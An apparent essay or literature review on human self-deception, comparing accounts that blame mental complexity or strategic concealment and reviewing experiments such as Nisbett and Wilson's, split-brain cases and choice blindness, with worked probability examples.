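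People also catch lies by checking the facts, and self-deception doesn't prevent that. A job applicant who sincerely believes that he finished his degree is caught as easily as a liar when the employer calls the university. But there are no records of motives to check. Someone who doubts that a donor only wanted to help has little evidence except the donor's manner and other behaviour. If self-deception evolved to fool listeners, we should expect people to deceive themselves especially often about their motives.

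Much of the evidence that von Hippel and Trivers collected shows that people misjudge themselves, but not that this makes their deception of others harder to detect. Experiments on persuasion have since tested that link more directly, although Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra, in *Self-deception Beyond Speculation*, still describe the empirical research on motivated false beliefs as limited.

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen, in *The Spandrels of Self-Deception*, points out that self-deceivers are often the only people who believe their own stories. He cites a study by Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross (1999) in which students' predictions about their romantic relationships were more optimistic and less accurate than those of their roommates and parents. Likewise, an average driver who thinks he is excellent may convince nobody else.

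A defender of the concealment account could answer that the student may need to convince their partner, rather than their roommates or parents. Sincere confidence might persuade the partner to stay, while roommates and parents have watched the couple argue and have less reason to care what the student thinks. The study did not test this possibility.

### The cost of a false belief

Van Leeuwen also argues that self-deception would usually harm the self-deceiver more than it helped. He imagines an early human who knows there is food by the river. Another man asks him about it. If he tells the truth, he gets half the food, and if he lies successfully, he gets all of it. But if he convinces himself that there is no food, he never goes to the river and gets nothing.

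If there are 10 units of food, a successful lie gains him 5 units over honesty, but believing the lie makes him lose all 10. With the earlier probabilities, the condition requires 0.15 × (5 + L) to be greater than 10, so L, the penalty for lying, would have to exceed about 62 units, more than six times the food he was lying about. Even then, he would do better to tell the truth and take his half.

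Van Leeuwen says that for self-deception to be beneficial in such a case, it would have to last only as long as the lie was useful. He thinks this sounds very unlike real self-deception, which can go on for years.

Defenders of the account can accept this argument for beliefs about food by the river. The condition favours self-deception where a false belief does little harm, as is often the case with beliefs about one's own motives. If the donor wrongly thinks he does not care about admiration, he may overestimate how much he will give when nobody is watching. This mistake is unlikely to harm him much, whereas looking vain could lose him the respect of his friends.

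Trivers has also suggested that self-deception can help people by making them optimistic about the future. Van Leeuwen asks whether Trivers means one capacity or two. If a single capacity evolved to help people lie, the benefits of optimism don't explain its origin. If there are two, the objections above still apply to the one for lying.

Pinker doubts that optimism requires a false belief. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth attempting at those odds, but a man will only try things he thinks have at least a 50% chance. Evolution could make him believe his chance is 70%, but making him willing to try anything above 30% would produce the same behaviour without the error. The false belief would be worse because he might also use it to decide how much money to borrow.

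### Where the truth goes

Self-deceivers may retain the truth in some form. Von Hippel and Trivers point out that people can have conscious memories and attitudes that differ from their unconscious ones. Suppose a man resents his brother but sincerely says he has forgiven him. If he retains the resentment unconsciously, he can still be wary when his brother asks for a loan. This makes his false belief less harmful to him, but it also brings back some of the risk of being found out, because the resentment may show in his face.

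A man selling his car may persuade a buyer more easily if he never learned that the engine was failing, because he can't reveal what he doesn't know. But he can't use that information later either, so if nobody buys the car, he will be driving it himself when the engine fails.

Pinker counts a false belief as self-deception only if the mind represents the same fact twice, once accurately and once with distortion, and the part with the accurate representation controls what the other part learns. Otherwise, the person is simply mistaken. Pinker mentions an experiment by Epley and Whitchurch (2008) on people's inflated images of their own faces, and asks what evidence there is that the brain also stores an accurate image.

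Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, takes almost the opposite view. He calls his position deflationary because it explains self-deception by ordinary motivated bias. He also challenges experiments that supposedly show people holding two contradictory beliefs at once. On his account, Allison, the mother who explained away her daughter's bad marks, need not know the truth at any level.

Mele's account challenges only part of the concealment account. Von Hippel and Trivers count biased searching and biased interpretation as self-deception, so they don't require a stored true belief. In Allison's case, the hidden state may be the desire that made her easy to convince. But Mele's account can explain self-deception without anyone else to deceive. Allison may be wrong only because the truth would hurt, so a defender of Trivers has to show that deceiving others helped to produce the bias.

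### A public-relations department

In *Modularity and the Social Mind* (2007), the psychologists Robert Kurzban and Athena Aktipis explain how one person can seem to be both deceiver and deceived. They think the mind consists of many specialised systems, one of which handles public relations. This system stores whatever information is useful for persuading others that the person is capable and good.

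On the modular view, the mind can work like a government with a press secretary. If ministers are secretly planning to raise taxes, it may be better not to tell the press secretary, so that she can sincerely deny it. Nobody in the government then believes both that taxes will rise and that they won't. Similarly, one part of the mind can hold information that another part lacks, which resolves the old paradox that lying to oneself seems to require believing and disbelieving the same thing.

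Calling this deception can then seem wrong, because the public-relations system merely lacks some information, as most parts of the mind do. The visual system has no access to memories of breakfast, for example, and nobody would say that it has been misled. Most of the workings of Fodor's modules are also inaccessible to the rest of the mind, for reasons unrelated to lying.

Defenders of the concealment account can drop the word "deception" and keep the theory. But they need evidence that the information fails to reach introspection because people who had it tended to give themselves away. Showing a division of labour within the mind is not enough, since one would exist on the complexity account too.

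In *Deceiving ourselves about self-deception*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2011) asks why people would bother to misinform themselves if they were only unconscious machines for survival and reproduction. One answer is that an unconscious machine could also benefit from misinforming itself if it had separate parts. For example, a robot might have one system that plans and another that talks. If other robots could inspect the system that talks, the robot could deceive them better by keeping its plans out of that system. This explains why information might stay in one part of the robot, but not why any of its states would be conscious.

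### Self-deception as a by-product

Even if self-deception is useful, it may exist for another reason. Van Leeuwen argues that it is a spandrel, a term that the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed from architecture. Spandrels are the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. Artists often decorate them, but they exist because of the shape of the arches. Van Leeuwen thinks self-deception similarly results from other features of human thought. For example, the ability to direct one's attention is useful, but it also lets a person turn away from bad news.

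Part of Van Leeuwen's argument is that if self-deception evolved to help people lie, the two should occur together much more often than they do. He imagines a quarterback who plays badly when he is nervous, and who convinces himself that his coach won't be angry if he has a bad game. The quarterback isn't trying to fool anyone. He might even prefer his friends to think that the coach will be furious, because they would feel sorry for him. The man who lies about food by the river, on the other hand, isn't deceiving himself, because he knows where the food is.

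The payoff condition predicts a looser match than this. The liar at the river fits the condition, because knowing where the food is matters too much for self-deception to be worthwhile. The quarterback is harder to explain. Defenders could say that the capacity evolved for deceiving others and now has other uses, just as people use their hands to play the piano. But if they say this about every case without an audience, no example could count against the theory.

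Van Leeuwen mainly criticises the idea of a separate module for self-deception, which he thinks would poorly explain how self-deception connects to the rest of human thought. He is sceptical of a weaker evolutionary theory but does not rule it out. His argument is also compatible with people learning what to hide from themselves. Even if the ability to look away from bad news is a by-product, a child whose parents scold her for envy may learn to use it on her envy in particular.

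### Hidden motives and loyal beliefs

Simler and Hanson apply Trivers's idea to much of ordinary life, including charity, medicine, education and politics. They think people often act from selfish motives but explain their behavior by nobler motives they sincerely believe they have.

They also describe false beliefs that can help the believer without hiding a selfish motive. Marathon runners watch their rivals for signs of exhaustion and push harder when they see any, so a runner who doesn't admit to himself how tired he is may discourage the rival behind him. Pinker would object if the belief only helped the runner keep going, but here it may also deceive a rival.

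Beliefs can show loyalty too. In a Chinese story that Simler and Hanson retell, the powerful official Zhao Gao brought a deer to a meeting with the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, and he later killed those who had not. People might say false things to please a powerful man, as these officials did, without believing them. Self-deception would have helped the officials only if Zhao Gao could tell sincere agreement from pretence.

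### Deceiving an audience of one

Drazen Prelec has suggested that people also try to impress themselves. In the theory of self-signalling, which he developed with Ronit Bodner, people do not fully know their own character and learn about it from their choices. A man who gives to a hospital therefore benefits both from helping the hospital and from getting some evidence that he is generous.

This gives him a reason to overlook why he gave. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that he thinks there is a 50% chance that he is generous, and that 80% of generous people would answer the appeal compared with 20% of everyone else. If he gives, he should become 80% confident that he is generous. But suppose he realises that a wish to feel generous raises the share of everyone else who gives to 60%. The probability that he is generous is then 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.30), or about 57%. Giving therefore raises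 his confidence by 30 percentage points if he overlooks this motive, but by only about 7 if he takes it into account.

Self-signalling does not require an audience, so Pinker's objection applies if the theory is meant to explain how self-deception evolved. A feeling of generosity that rests on poor evidence has no obvious survival value. But the feeling is pleasant, and learning may favour habits that produce it. Self-signalling could therefore explain why the donor misreads his motive even after giving anonymously, which Trivers's theory does not easily explain.

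### Privacy as a remedy

In *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) argues that many apparent biases come from a strong desire to look good combined with a limited ability to lie. He doubts that tracking reality is the main thing that shapes people's conscious beliefs. If he is right, people should deceive themselves less when they can keep their thoughts private, because an unflattering belief that nobody else can detect does little harm to their reputation.

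In *Irrationality is Socially Strategic*, written for an online community interested in improving human reasoning, Valentine (2026) applies this account to therapy and suggests that people should not automatically tell others what they have just learned about themselves. If every insight becomes public, they cannot safely have the embarrassing ones. A man who is attracted to other men but lives among people who hate homosexuality may need to know that he can keep a secret before he can admit the attraction to himself.

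A change in the audience's reaction could also work. Valentine describes a wife who suddenly dislikes a young woman who has been flirting with her husband. If the wife fears that people will think her insecure, she has a reason to believe the young woman is simply annoying. But if her friends admire people who can admit to jealousy, she can say she is probably being unfair because she feels threatened. Under the payoff condition, she no longer loses anything by admitting the truth, so she has no reason to hide it from herself.

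Valentine also contrasts self-deception with optical illusions. When people learn that an illusion is causing them trouble, they try to correct for it. But they often resist solving other problems, and Valentine takes this resistance as a sign that the problem brings a social benefit. For example, someone who keeps joining gyms and giving up may enjoy the sympathy of friends who do the same. Valentine admits having no solid argument that nearly all such problems are social, and relies mainly on personal experience. Some problems may persist just because they are hard to solve. The same person may keep giving up because exercise is tiring and the results take months to appear.

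## Predictions that separate the two accounts

Either account can explain almost any single failure of self-knowledge after the fact. If a man cannot say why he keeps quarrelling with his brother, one psychologist can answer that his reasons are too complex to describe, and another that they would embarrass him. To tell the accounts apart, we have to work out what each one predicts before we look at the evidence.

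Wilson and Dunn's conditions for repression already include one such prediction, that the hidden material should be recoverable. The table below gives each account's predictions on five questions. The last column gives a confound for each question, something that could produce the result one account predicts even if the other were true.

| Question | Complexity account | Concealment account | Main confound |
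|---|---|---|---|
| Which states are hidden? | Intricate ones, whether or not they are embarrassing | Embarrassing ones, even if they are simple | People rarely discuss embarrassing states, so they get little practice at describing them |
| Which way do errors lean? | In no consistent direction, or towards the usual explanation | Towards whatever makes the person look good | The usual explanation is often the flattering one |
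| Do reports change with the audience and the stakes? | Hardly at all | Yes, they improve when disclosure is safe | Liars also become more honest, and relaxed people try harder |
| Do better concepts, training or feedback restore access? | Often, if a signal gets through | Rarely, unless disclosure also becomes less costly | A new concept may also make the state less shameful |
| Does the agent resist correction? | No more than with any other surprising claim | Yes, especially if the correction is unflattering | People have good reasons to defend long-held beliefs |

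Commentators on von Hippel and Trivers's theory asked, among other things, whether ordinary thinking could explain errors that look motivated. *Reflections on self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) concluded that none of the ten main questions they raised required major changes to the theory. But confounds like this one make the theory hard to test, and each requires a different comparison.

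### Which states are hidden

A self-model can represent only part of the system it describes, so the complexity account predicts that intricate states will be harder to report than simple ones. The concealment account predicts that people will misreport even a simple state if admitting it would harm them more than the false belief does. A good test would compare two equally simple states, one more embarrassing than the other, such as wanting to be admired and wanting to help.

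Psychologists often find that the attitudes people report differ from those suggested by indirect measures, such as how quickly they respond to a word. Wilson and Dunn note that this gap appears even for attitudes to fruit and bugs, about which few people have anything to hide, so people disguising their real views may not fully explain it. The gap would support the concealment account only if it were larger for embarrassing attitudes than for neutral ones.

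A larger gap might still come from lack of practice. A child hears hundreds of conversations about being tired or hungry, and very few about enjoying a friend's failure. Researchers could check this by asking people to describe the same state in someone else. If a woman can describe her neighbour's envy in detail, she does not lack the words for her own.

If most hidden states turned out to be complicated, that result would also be ambiguous, because complicated states are easier to conceal. Van Leeuwen points out in *Finite Rational Self-Deceivers* that people can hardly deceive themselves about whether they have reached the airport on time. Parents can more easily deceive themselves about a child's intelligence, since the evidence is often mixed. Strategic concealment might therefore explain some of the hidden states, because complicated states may be the only ones people can get away with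 misreading.

### Which way errors lean

If a state is hidden because it is too complex to introspect, people have to guess at it, and some of their guesses should make them look worse than they are. If it is hidden by strategic concealment, their errors should mostly favour them.

Errors that consistently lean in one direction are not enough to show strategic concealment. In studies that Wilson and Dunn describe, people overestimated how steep a hill was, and joggers gave higher estimates after a long run, although they could still tilt a board accurately to match the slope. This error may help tired people save energy, but it doesn't improve their reputation. Self-reports can also lean one way without any motive. For example, if everyone in a town believes that rain causes headaches, they will all blame their headaches on the rain.

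Common explanations can also produce flattering errors. Most people would probably say that a stranger who gave money to a hospital wanted to help, and a donor who applies this explanation to himself will get a flattering answer without seeking one. An investigator should therefore ask the donor about his own gift and about a stranger's gift in the same circumstances. If the donor suspects vanity only in the stranger, the common explanation cannot account for the difference, although the donor's memory of his own kind thoughts still might.

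Defenders of the concealment account also need to specify in advance which errors would benefit the person. A man who hates bookkeeping may gain from sincerely believing he is bad with numbers. Some motivated errors benefit nobody. Van Leeuwen gives the example of Othello, who wants his wife to be faithful, has good evidence that she is, and convinces himself that she isn't. Van Leeuwen counts this as self-deception, but it is hard to see what Othello gains from it.

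### Whether reports change with the audience

A woman dislikes a new colleague and cannot say why. If she dislikes him because he threatens her position, the concealment account predicts that she will be more likely to recognise this when talking to a stranger on a train than when talking to her manager. If she dislikes him because he resembles a teacher she has forgotten, it should make no difference whom she is talking to.

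However, she may have known the reason all along and lied to her manager. *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, by Von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin, reviews three kinds of evidence that people believe their own flattering claims. People make such claims without an audience. They make more of them when a second task occupies their minds, which should make strategic lying harder. They also make claims they know someone will check. In one study, students overstated their scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, even though they knew the researchers would look up the real ones.

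None of this is conclusive. Boasting may be such a strong habit that people do it without an audience or much thought. The students may have exaggerated their scores to other people so often that the false number replaced the true one in memory.

Flattering claims that persist in private also pose a problem for the concealment account. They look sincere, but they show that privacy did not improve the report. A defender can reply that one afternoon of privacy will not undo years of hiding something. This may well be true, but unless the defender says how much privacy would be enough, no result could count against the account.

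The self-signalling theory raises a further problem, since it holds that people also try to impress themselves. McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011), in *Protesting too much*, use it to explain why self-deceivers often say things they do not seem to believe, sometimes in a ritualistic way. If the theory is right, people still have themselves to impress when no one else is in the room.

Investigators can change the stakes by paying people for accuracy. In an experiment by Anderson and Green, which Wilson and Dunn describe, participants learned pairs of words such as "ordeal" and "roach", then practised seeing the first word without thinking of the second. Later they had trouble recalling the second words, even when the researchers offered them money. The participants were deliberately suppressing harmless material, but the result suggests that a person may be unable to retrieve something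 even after the reason for avoiding it has gone. If payment fails to improve a person's report, that is therefore only weak evidence for the complexity account.

### Whether concepts, training and feedback help

On the complexity account, people should get better at describing some of their own states if they learn the right concepts, just as music lessons help a beginner describe a chord. On the concealment account, learning the concepts may not help. For example, a woman who benefits from overlooking her own envy may learn a great deal about envy but recognize it only in her sister.

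In a study by Schultheiss and Brunstein that Wilson and Dunn discuss, some participants listened to a detailed description of a situation they were about to face, such as a competitive video game, and imagined how it would make them feel. The motives they then reported closely matched their motives on an indirect measure, while in the comparison group the two were unrelated. This favours the complexity account, because the exercise gave people a better cue to their motives without changing who would hear their answers.

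The motive was a desire for power, which people may not like to admit, and imagining a competitive game could have made it seem more acceptable. An experimenter could test this by teaching one group to call the motive "competitive spirit" and another to call it "a wish to dominate". If both terms describe the motive equally well but only the kinder one helps people recognize it, then shame was part of what kept it hidden.

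Training can also appear to work when nobody has learned anything. Some psychologists thought that focusing on one's feelings made them easier to report, because people who did so later behaved more in line with their stated attitudes. Silvia and Gendolla argued that the exercise instead made people more motivated to act on what they had said. For example, a man who reflects on how generous he is may give more the next day. Investigators therefore need to measure the state before the training starts.

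### Whether the agent resists correction

A woman who learns that she recognises her former colleague mainly by his walk will probably find it interesting. She is less likely to welcome the news that she voted against his promotion because she envied him. *Self Deception and Failure to Modulate Responses* (2003) describes self-deception as ignoring emotionally charged evidence of error rather than exploring what it means. According to the paper, self-deceivers therefore hold rigidly to their existing views.

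Clinging to a view can be sensible, however. Van Leeuwen notes that beliefs support one another, so a person who overhauled them whenever something failed to fit would never have a settled view of anything. A man who has thought himself generous for 40 years has many memories that support that belief. A fair test compares his responses to two equally surprising corrections, one unflattering and one flattering. If he resists the claim that his gift was vain but readily accepts that an apparently selfish act was kind, his old beliefs do not explain the difference.

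### Four cases

English speakers say "a big red balloon" and not "a red big balloon", but most of them cannot state the rule. The rule is intricate, and nobody has a reason to hide it. Speakers' wrong guesses about it don't flatter them, and they won't guess any better in private. A teacher can explain the rule in a few minutes, and the class will accept it without resistance. All of this fits the complexity account. The concealment account may better fit a man who says "ain't" but sincerely denies it, because other people may look down on him for saying it.

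A chess master's judgement that a position is good for White also fits the complexity account, since it draws on thousands of earlier games. Studying annotated games will help him explain more of the judgement, but never all of it. His explanation may still be biased in his favour. He might sincerely tell a journalist that he calculated eight moves ahead when he played on a hunch.

Jealousy is harder to classify. It has a common name, people easily see it in others, and admitting to it can be humiliating, which suggests concealment. But jealousy also comes mixed with anger, fear and suspicion, so a husband who says that his wife's friend is arrogant may be correctly reporting most of what he feels. If he recognised his jealousy after someone he admires confessed to the same feeling, that would be some evidence of concealment, because the confession makes the admission safer. However, the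 confession might have helped him mainly by showing him what jealousy feels like.

The donor's wish for status is the best candidate for concealment because it is simple to describe but unflattering to admit. An investigator should ask him whether he wanted admiration rather than how much the wish affected his gift, since the complexity account can easily explain a mistake about causes.

### Mixed accounts

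Complexity and concealment can also work together in at least three ways. First, complexity can make it easier to hide an unwelcome truth from oneself. If self-deception works by turning attention away from bad news, as Van Leeuwen thinks, a person needs something more comforting to think about instead. In his example, a college dropout who wants to believe that he doesn't need a degree can dwell on the few facts that support him.

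In a similar test, von Hippel and colleagues gave 108 students two sets of tedious arithmetic problems. They told the students that a fault in the program would reveal the answer unless they pressed the space bar in time, and that nobody would know who had seen the answers. In one set the students had ten seconds to press the bar, so a student who saw the answer had almost certainly let it appear on purpose. In the other they had one second, which was long enough, but a student who saw the answer had the excuse of having been too slow.

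The students also did two unfamiliar tasks and received made-up results, good for one and bad for the other. Some then rated the task they had supposedly done well on as more important. These self-serving students cheated more than the others, but only on the set where they could tell themselves they had been too slow. Two more experiments found the same pattern, and a questionnaire meant to measure self-deception did not predict it. The excuse would have worked on an experimenter too, so the result depends partly on whether the students believed nobody could catch them.

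Introspective access may also never develop where it would do harm. Suppose that noticing a certain motive would make people reveal it to others. Natural selection would then not favor the connection that lets them notice it. Making disclosure safe would not reveal the motive, because nothing is suppressing it. This explanation still belongs to the concealment account, since the harm from disclosure helps to explain why the connection is missing, but on most of the tests in the table the motive would look like a case of plain inability.

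Finally, a person may fill a gap in self-knowledge with a flattering guess even when no motive caused the gap. A manager who doesn't realize that she rejected a candidate because of his unpleasant laugh may settle on his lack of experience, which sounds more professional. Her motives affect which explanation she chooses, but they don't hide the real cause. If she could speak without any risk to her reputation, she might drop the explanation, but she would have to say she doesn't know why she rejected him. In the same situation, a person whose motive had been concealed could become able to give the real reason.

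So we have to ask which account is right for each hidden state separately. A woman may be unable to state a rule of grammar because it is complicated, and unable to see her jealousy because seeing it would humiliate her, and we can learn little about one from evidence about the other. A single state can also need both accounts. Complexity explains why the manager cannot find the cause, and concern for her reputation explains what she says instead.

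### A worked example

We can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much we can learn from one test. Suppose, using invented figures, that concealment explains 100 of 1,000 hidden states of a particular kind and inability explains the other 900. An investigator makes disclosure safe, and reports improve in 60% of the concealment cases and 5% of the inability cases. The remaining 40% of concealment cases allow for states that stay inaccessible after the danger has passed, including those for which access never developed.

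Reports then improve in 60 concealment cases and 45 inability cases. If the investigator picks one of the improved reports at random, the probability that it involves concealment is

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.060 ÷ 0.105 ≈ 57%.

The test has raised the probability from 10% to 57%, a large change but far from proof. If a report does not improve, the probability falls to 40 ÷ 895, or about 4%.

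This calculation assumes that safety does little for people who lack access, but feeling safe may also help them concentrate, search their memories for longer and be more willing to offer an uncertain answer. If this raises the rate of improvement in the inability cases from 5% to 20%, 180 of them improve, and the probability of concealment is only 60 ÷ 240 = 25%. If extra effort also raises the rate in the concealment cases from 60% to 70%, the probability is still only 70 ÷ 250 = 28%.

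Ordinary liars would also lower the figure. If the investigator had mistaken 30 liars for people with hidden states, and all of them told the truth once it was safe, the figure would fall from 57% to 60 ÷ 135, or about 44%.

An investigator can estimate the effect of effort by asking the same people about states that nobody would want to hide. If making disclosure safer improves those reports just as much, it is probably leading people to try harder. She could also pay a second group for accurate answers without making disclosure safer.

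The result also depends on the starting probability of concealment, which should differ between kinds of mental state. For a donor's wish for status, someone might reasonably start at 50%, and the original rates of improvement would raise that to 92%. For a rule of grammar, even one in 1,000 seems too high. From that starting point, if a speaker managed to state the rule after a promise of confidentiality, the probability that she had been concealing it would still be only about 1%.

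## Human evidence: wrong reports where there is nothing to hide

People often give wrong explanations for their choices even when the choices are harmless. Psychologists have found people giving false reasons for preferring one pair of stockings or one photograph to another, where the real reason would have embarrassed hardly anyone.

### Stockings, detergent and two cords

Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried look that seemed to suggest they had misheard the question or thought the interviewer was mad. In a larger survey, 378 people compared four different nightgowns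 and also favoured the one on the right.

The stockings were identical, so no real difference in quality can have decided the choice. But the shoppers may have had a small motive to deny the truth, since Nisbett and Wilson concede that admitting it could have made them feel foolish.

Another experiment tested a more innocent influence. It had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then asked them to name a detergent. Those who had learned that pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, learning the words doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

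When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. These reports bore little relation to the real effects. For some words, no students reported an influence, and for others, the number who reported one was more than twice the number actually influenced.

The doubling also means that about half the students who gave the expected answer after learning a pair would have given it anyway. For them, "my mother uses it" may have been the right explanation. The experiment shows that the students as a group left out the influence of the pairs, but it doesn't show which students were wrong.

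An experiment with a larger effect is harder to dismiss in this way. Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people a fake pill before a series of electric shocks and said it would cause trembling and a pounding heart. These people accepted four times as much current as others, apparently because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. Only 3 of the 12 recalled making that connection. In one typical answer, a participant said he had got used to shocks by building radios as a boy. If the pill had affected only those three, they would have had to take about 13 times the usual current to produce that average, which seems unlikely. However, the other nine may have preferred to credit their own toughness.

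Norman Maier's two-cord problem from 1931 is a clearer example. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. Most people didn't think of this until Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving. They then typically found the answer within 45 seconds. When he asked how they had found it, they said that it had just dawned on them. One participant, a psychology professor, reported picturing monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

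Wanting credit for solving the problem alone doesn't explain the mistake. Maier gave some people a useless hint, by twirling a weight on a cord, and then the useful one. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and the useful one hadn't. They gave up as much credit by naming the useless hint as they would have by naming the useful one.

People also report influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting it made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. In another experiment, students rated a film they had watched while someone ran a power saw outside. The noise hadn't lowered their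 ratings, but 55% said it had. Nisbett and Wilson admit that these students may have been giving the answer they thought the experimenter expected. Still, someone trying to hide an influence would leave it out of her explanation, whereas these students added influences that didn't exist.

### Explaining oneself as a stranger would

If people explain their behaviour with shared ideas about what causes what, as Nisbett and Wilson think, an outsider should be able to explain it just as well. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, was academically excellent, had been in a car accident or had spilled coffee at the interview, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how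 much each detail had influenced them. A separate group of observers read only one-line descriptions of the details and predicted how each would affect their own ratings.

The table shows how closely the answers matched, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' predictions | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
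| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but people who had never seen the file also identified those influences correctly. Both groups were about equally wrong about what had influenced the ratings of the other three qualities. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

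Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. Their reanalysis of this one found clear evidence that the women did have access to their own mental processes. Each correlation is based on only five pairs of averages, one for each detail. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.11 from five pairs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.90.

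Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, also rejected the comparison with observers as a test of introspection. A reader may find the right answer by introspection while an observer guesses it, so their agreement on intelligence doesn't show that they used the same method. Agreement on wrong answers is better evidence of this, because readers who could see what influenced them should have done better than the observers.

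### The interpreter

Surgeons have treated some cases of severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. The left half controls the right hand, receives what the eyes see on the right, and usually controls speech. The right half controls the left hand and receives what the eyes see on the left. After the operation, researchers can show something to only one half of the brain.

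In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described showing a patient known as P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asking him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

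The researchers knew that the left hand had chosen the shovel because of the snow picture. The half of the brain that controls speech had never received that picture, but it had seen the hand's choice and produced an explanation that fitted. Gazzaniga called the system responsible the "interpreter" and argued that everyone has one. Carruthers's theory also implies that people explain themselves this way.

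P.S. had no reason to hide the snow. In the four steps from state to report, the signal failed because a surgeon had cut its pathway. But this evidence comes from a handful of patients with long histories of epilepsy. It shows how a person may explain an action when the speaking half of the brain has no access to the cause, but not how often this happens in an intact brain.

### Choice blindness

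Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, noted that psychologists constantly cited Nisbett and Wilson's article but had no research programme continuing its work. Their new method could detect when an individual gave false reasons, whereas most of the earlier experiments could only compare groups.

In the first experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

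The participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including everyone who later revealed a suspicion raised the figure to no more than 26%. Even with unlimited time and very different-looking faces, they immediately caught at most 27% of the swaps. When the researchers asked afterwards whether they would notice such a swap, 84% said they would.

Some of the participants' reasons could apply only to the face they hadn't chosen. For example, a participant who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Other reasons must have come from the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had liked her smile. Many were too general to connect with either face. Three people rated the explanations without knowing which photographs had been swapped. On average, they found the explanations for choices the participants hadn't made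 just as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too polite to say so. The same group later got similar results with jam and tea, where tasters caught no more than a third of the swaps overall. They missed at least half even when the researchers replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit.

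A participant who says he chose a woman for her dark hair, when he in fact rejected her, cannot be reporting the real reason for his choice. He gains nothing obvious from the mistake, so this is good evidence that people confabulate without a motive to hide anything. True and false explanations can sound equally sincere, so even if nobody can tell them apart, it doesn't follow that people also make up their reasons for real choices, a possibility Johansson and colleagues raise. The false explanations also arose because the experimenter gave participants misleading evidence about what they had chosen, which people rarely face in ordinary life.

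### Processes, causes and better questions

Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that researchers confuse a decision process with its psychological causes. Suppose a shopper says she chose the last pair of stockings because they felt softest. She may be right that this impression determined her choice, even though the pair felt softest only because she touched it last. On this reading, her introspection worked, and she was unaware only of what caused the impression.

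This defence works for some reports, but the shopper is still unaware of something that changed her choice. Her case also shows that a hidden cause can be simple, since "It was on the right" is easy to understand and say. If the complexity account explains why she misses it, the reason must be that no signal of the influence reached her self-monitoring, or that she had no use for one, because she didn't lack the words.

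Another complaint is that researchers ask too late. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who defended the use of verbal reports in psychology, preferred to have people think aloud as they worked. Nisbett and Wilson usually asked within minutes or seconds, but they acknowledged that they didn't interrupt people in the middle of a decision or train them to observe one. Their results therefore concern what people can ordinarily say afterwards, and don't rule out that some people could do better.

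In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment, but had an expert interviewer help participants describe how they had made some of their choices. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. The interview may have worked partly by fixing the chosen face in memory, which would make a swap easier to spot without revealing what had made the face attractive. Even so, the result shows that better questioning could have prevented much of the blindness in the original experiment.

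In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), Wilson accepted that his 1977 claims had gone too far. He still thought that people could not gain direct access to the adaptive unconscious by trying harder.

Morris (2025) argues in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* that some of these processes may be open to introspection. The title refers to an experiment in which people concentrating on another task failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Morris suggests that people similarly overlook events in their own minds. For example, someone estimating how common murder is might try to think of examples and judge by how easily they come to mind. She could perhaps learn to notice herself doing this, though probably not how her memory finds each example. Morris calls the existing evidence circumstantial. Much of it comes from therapists whose patients learn to notice automatic thoughts,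 but a patient could instead be learning to give the explanations a therapist expects.

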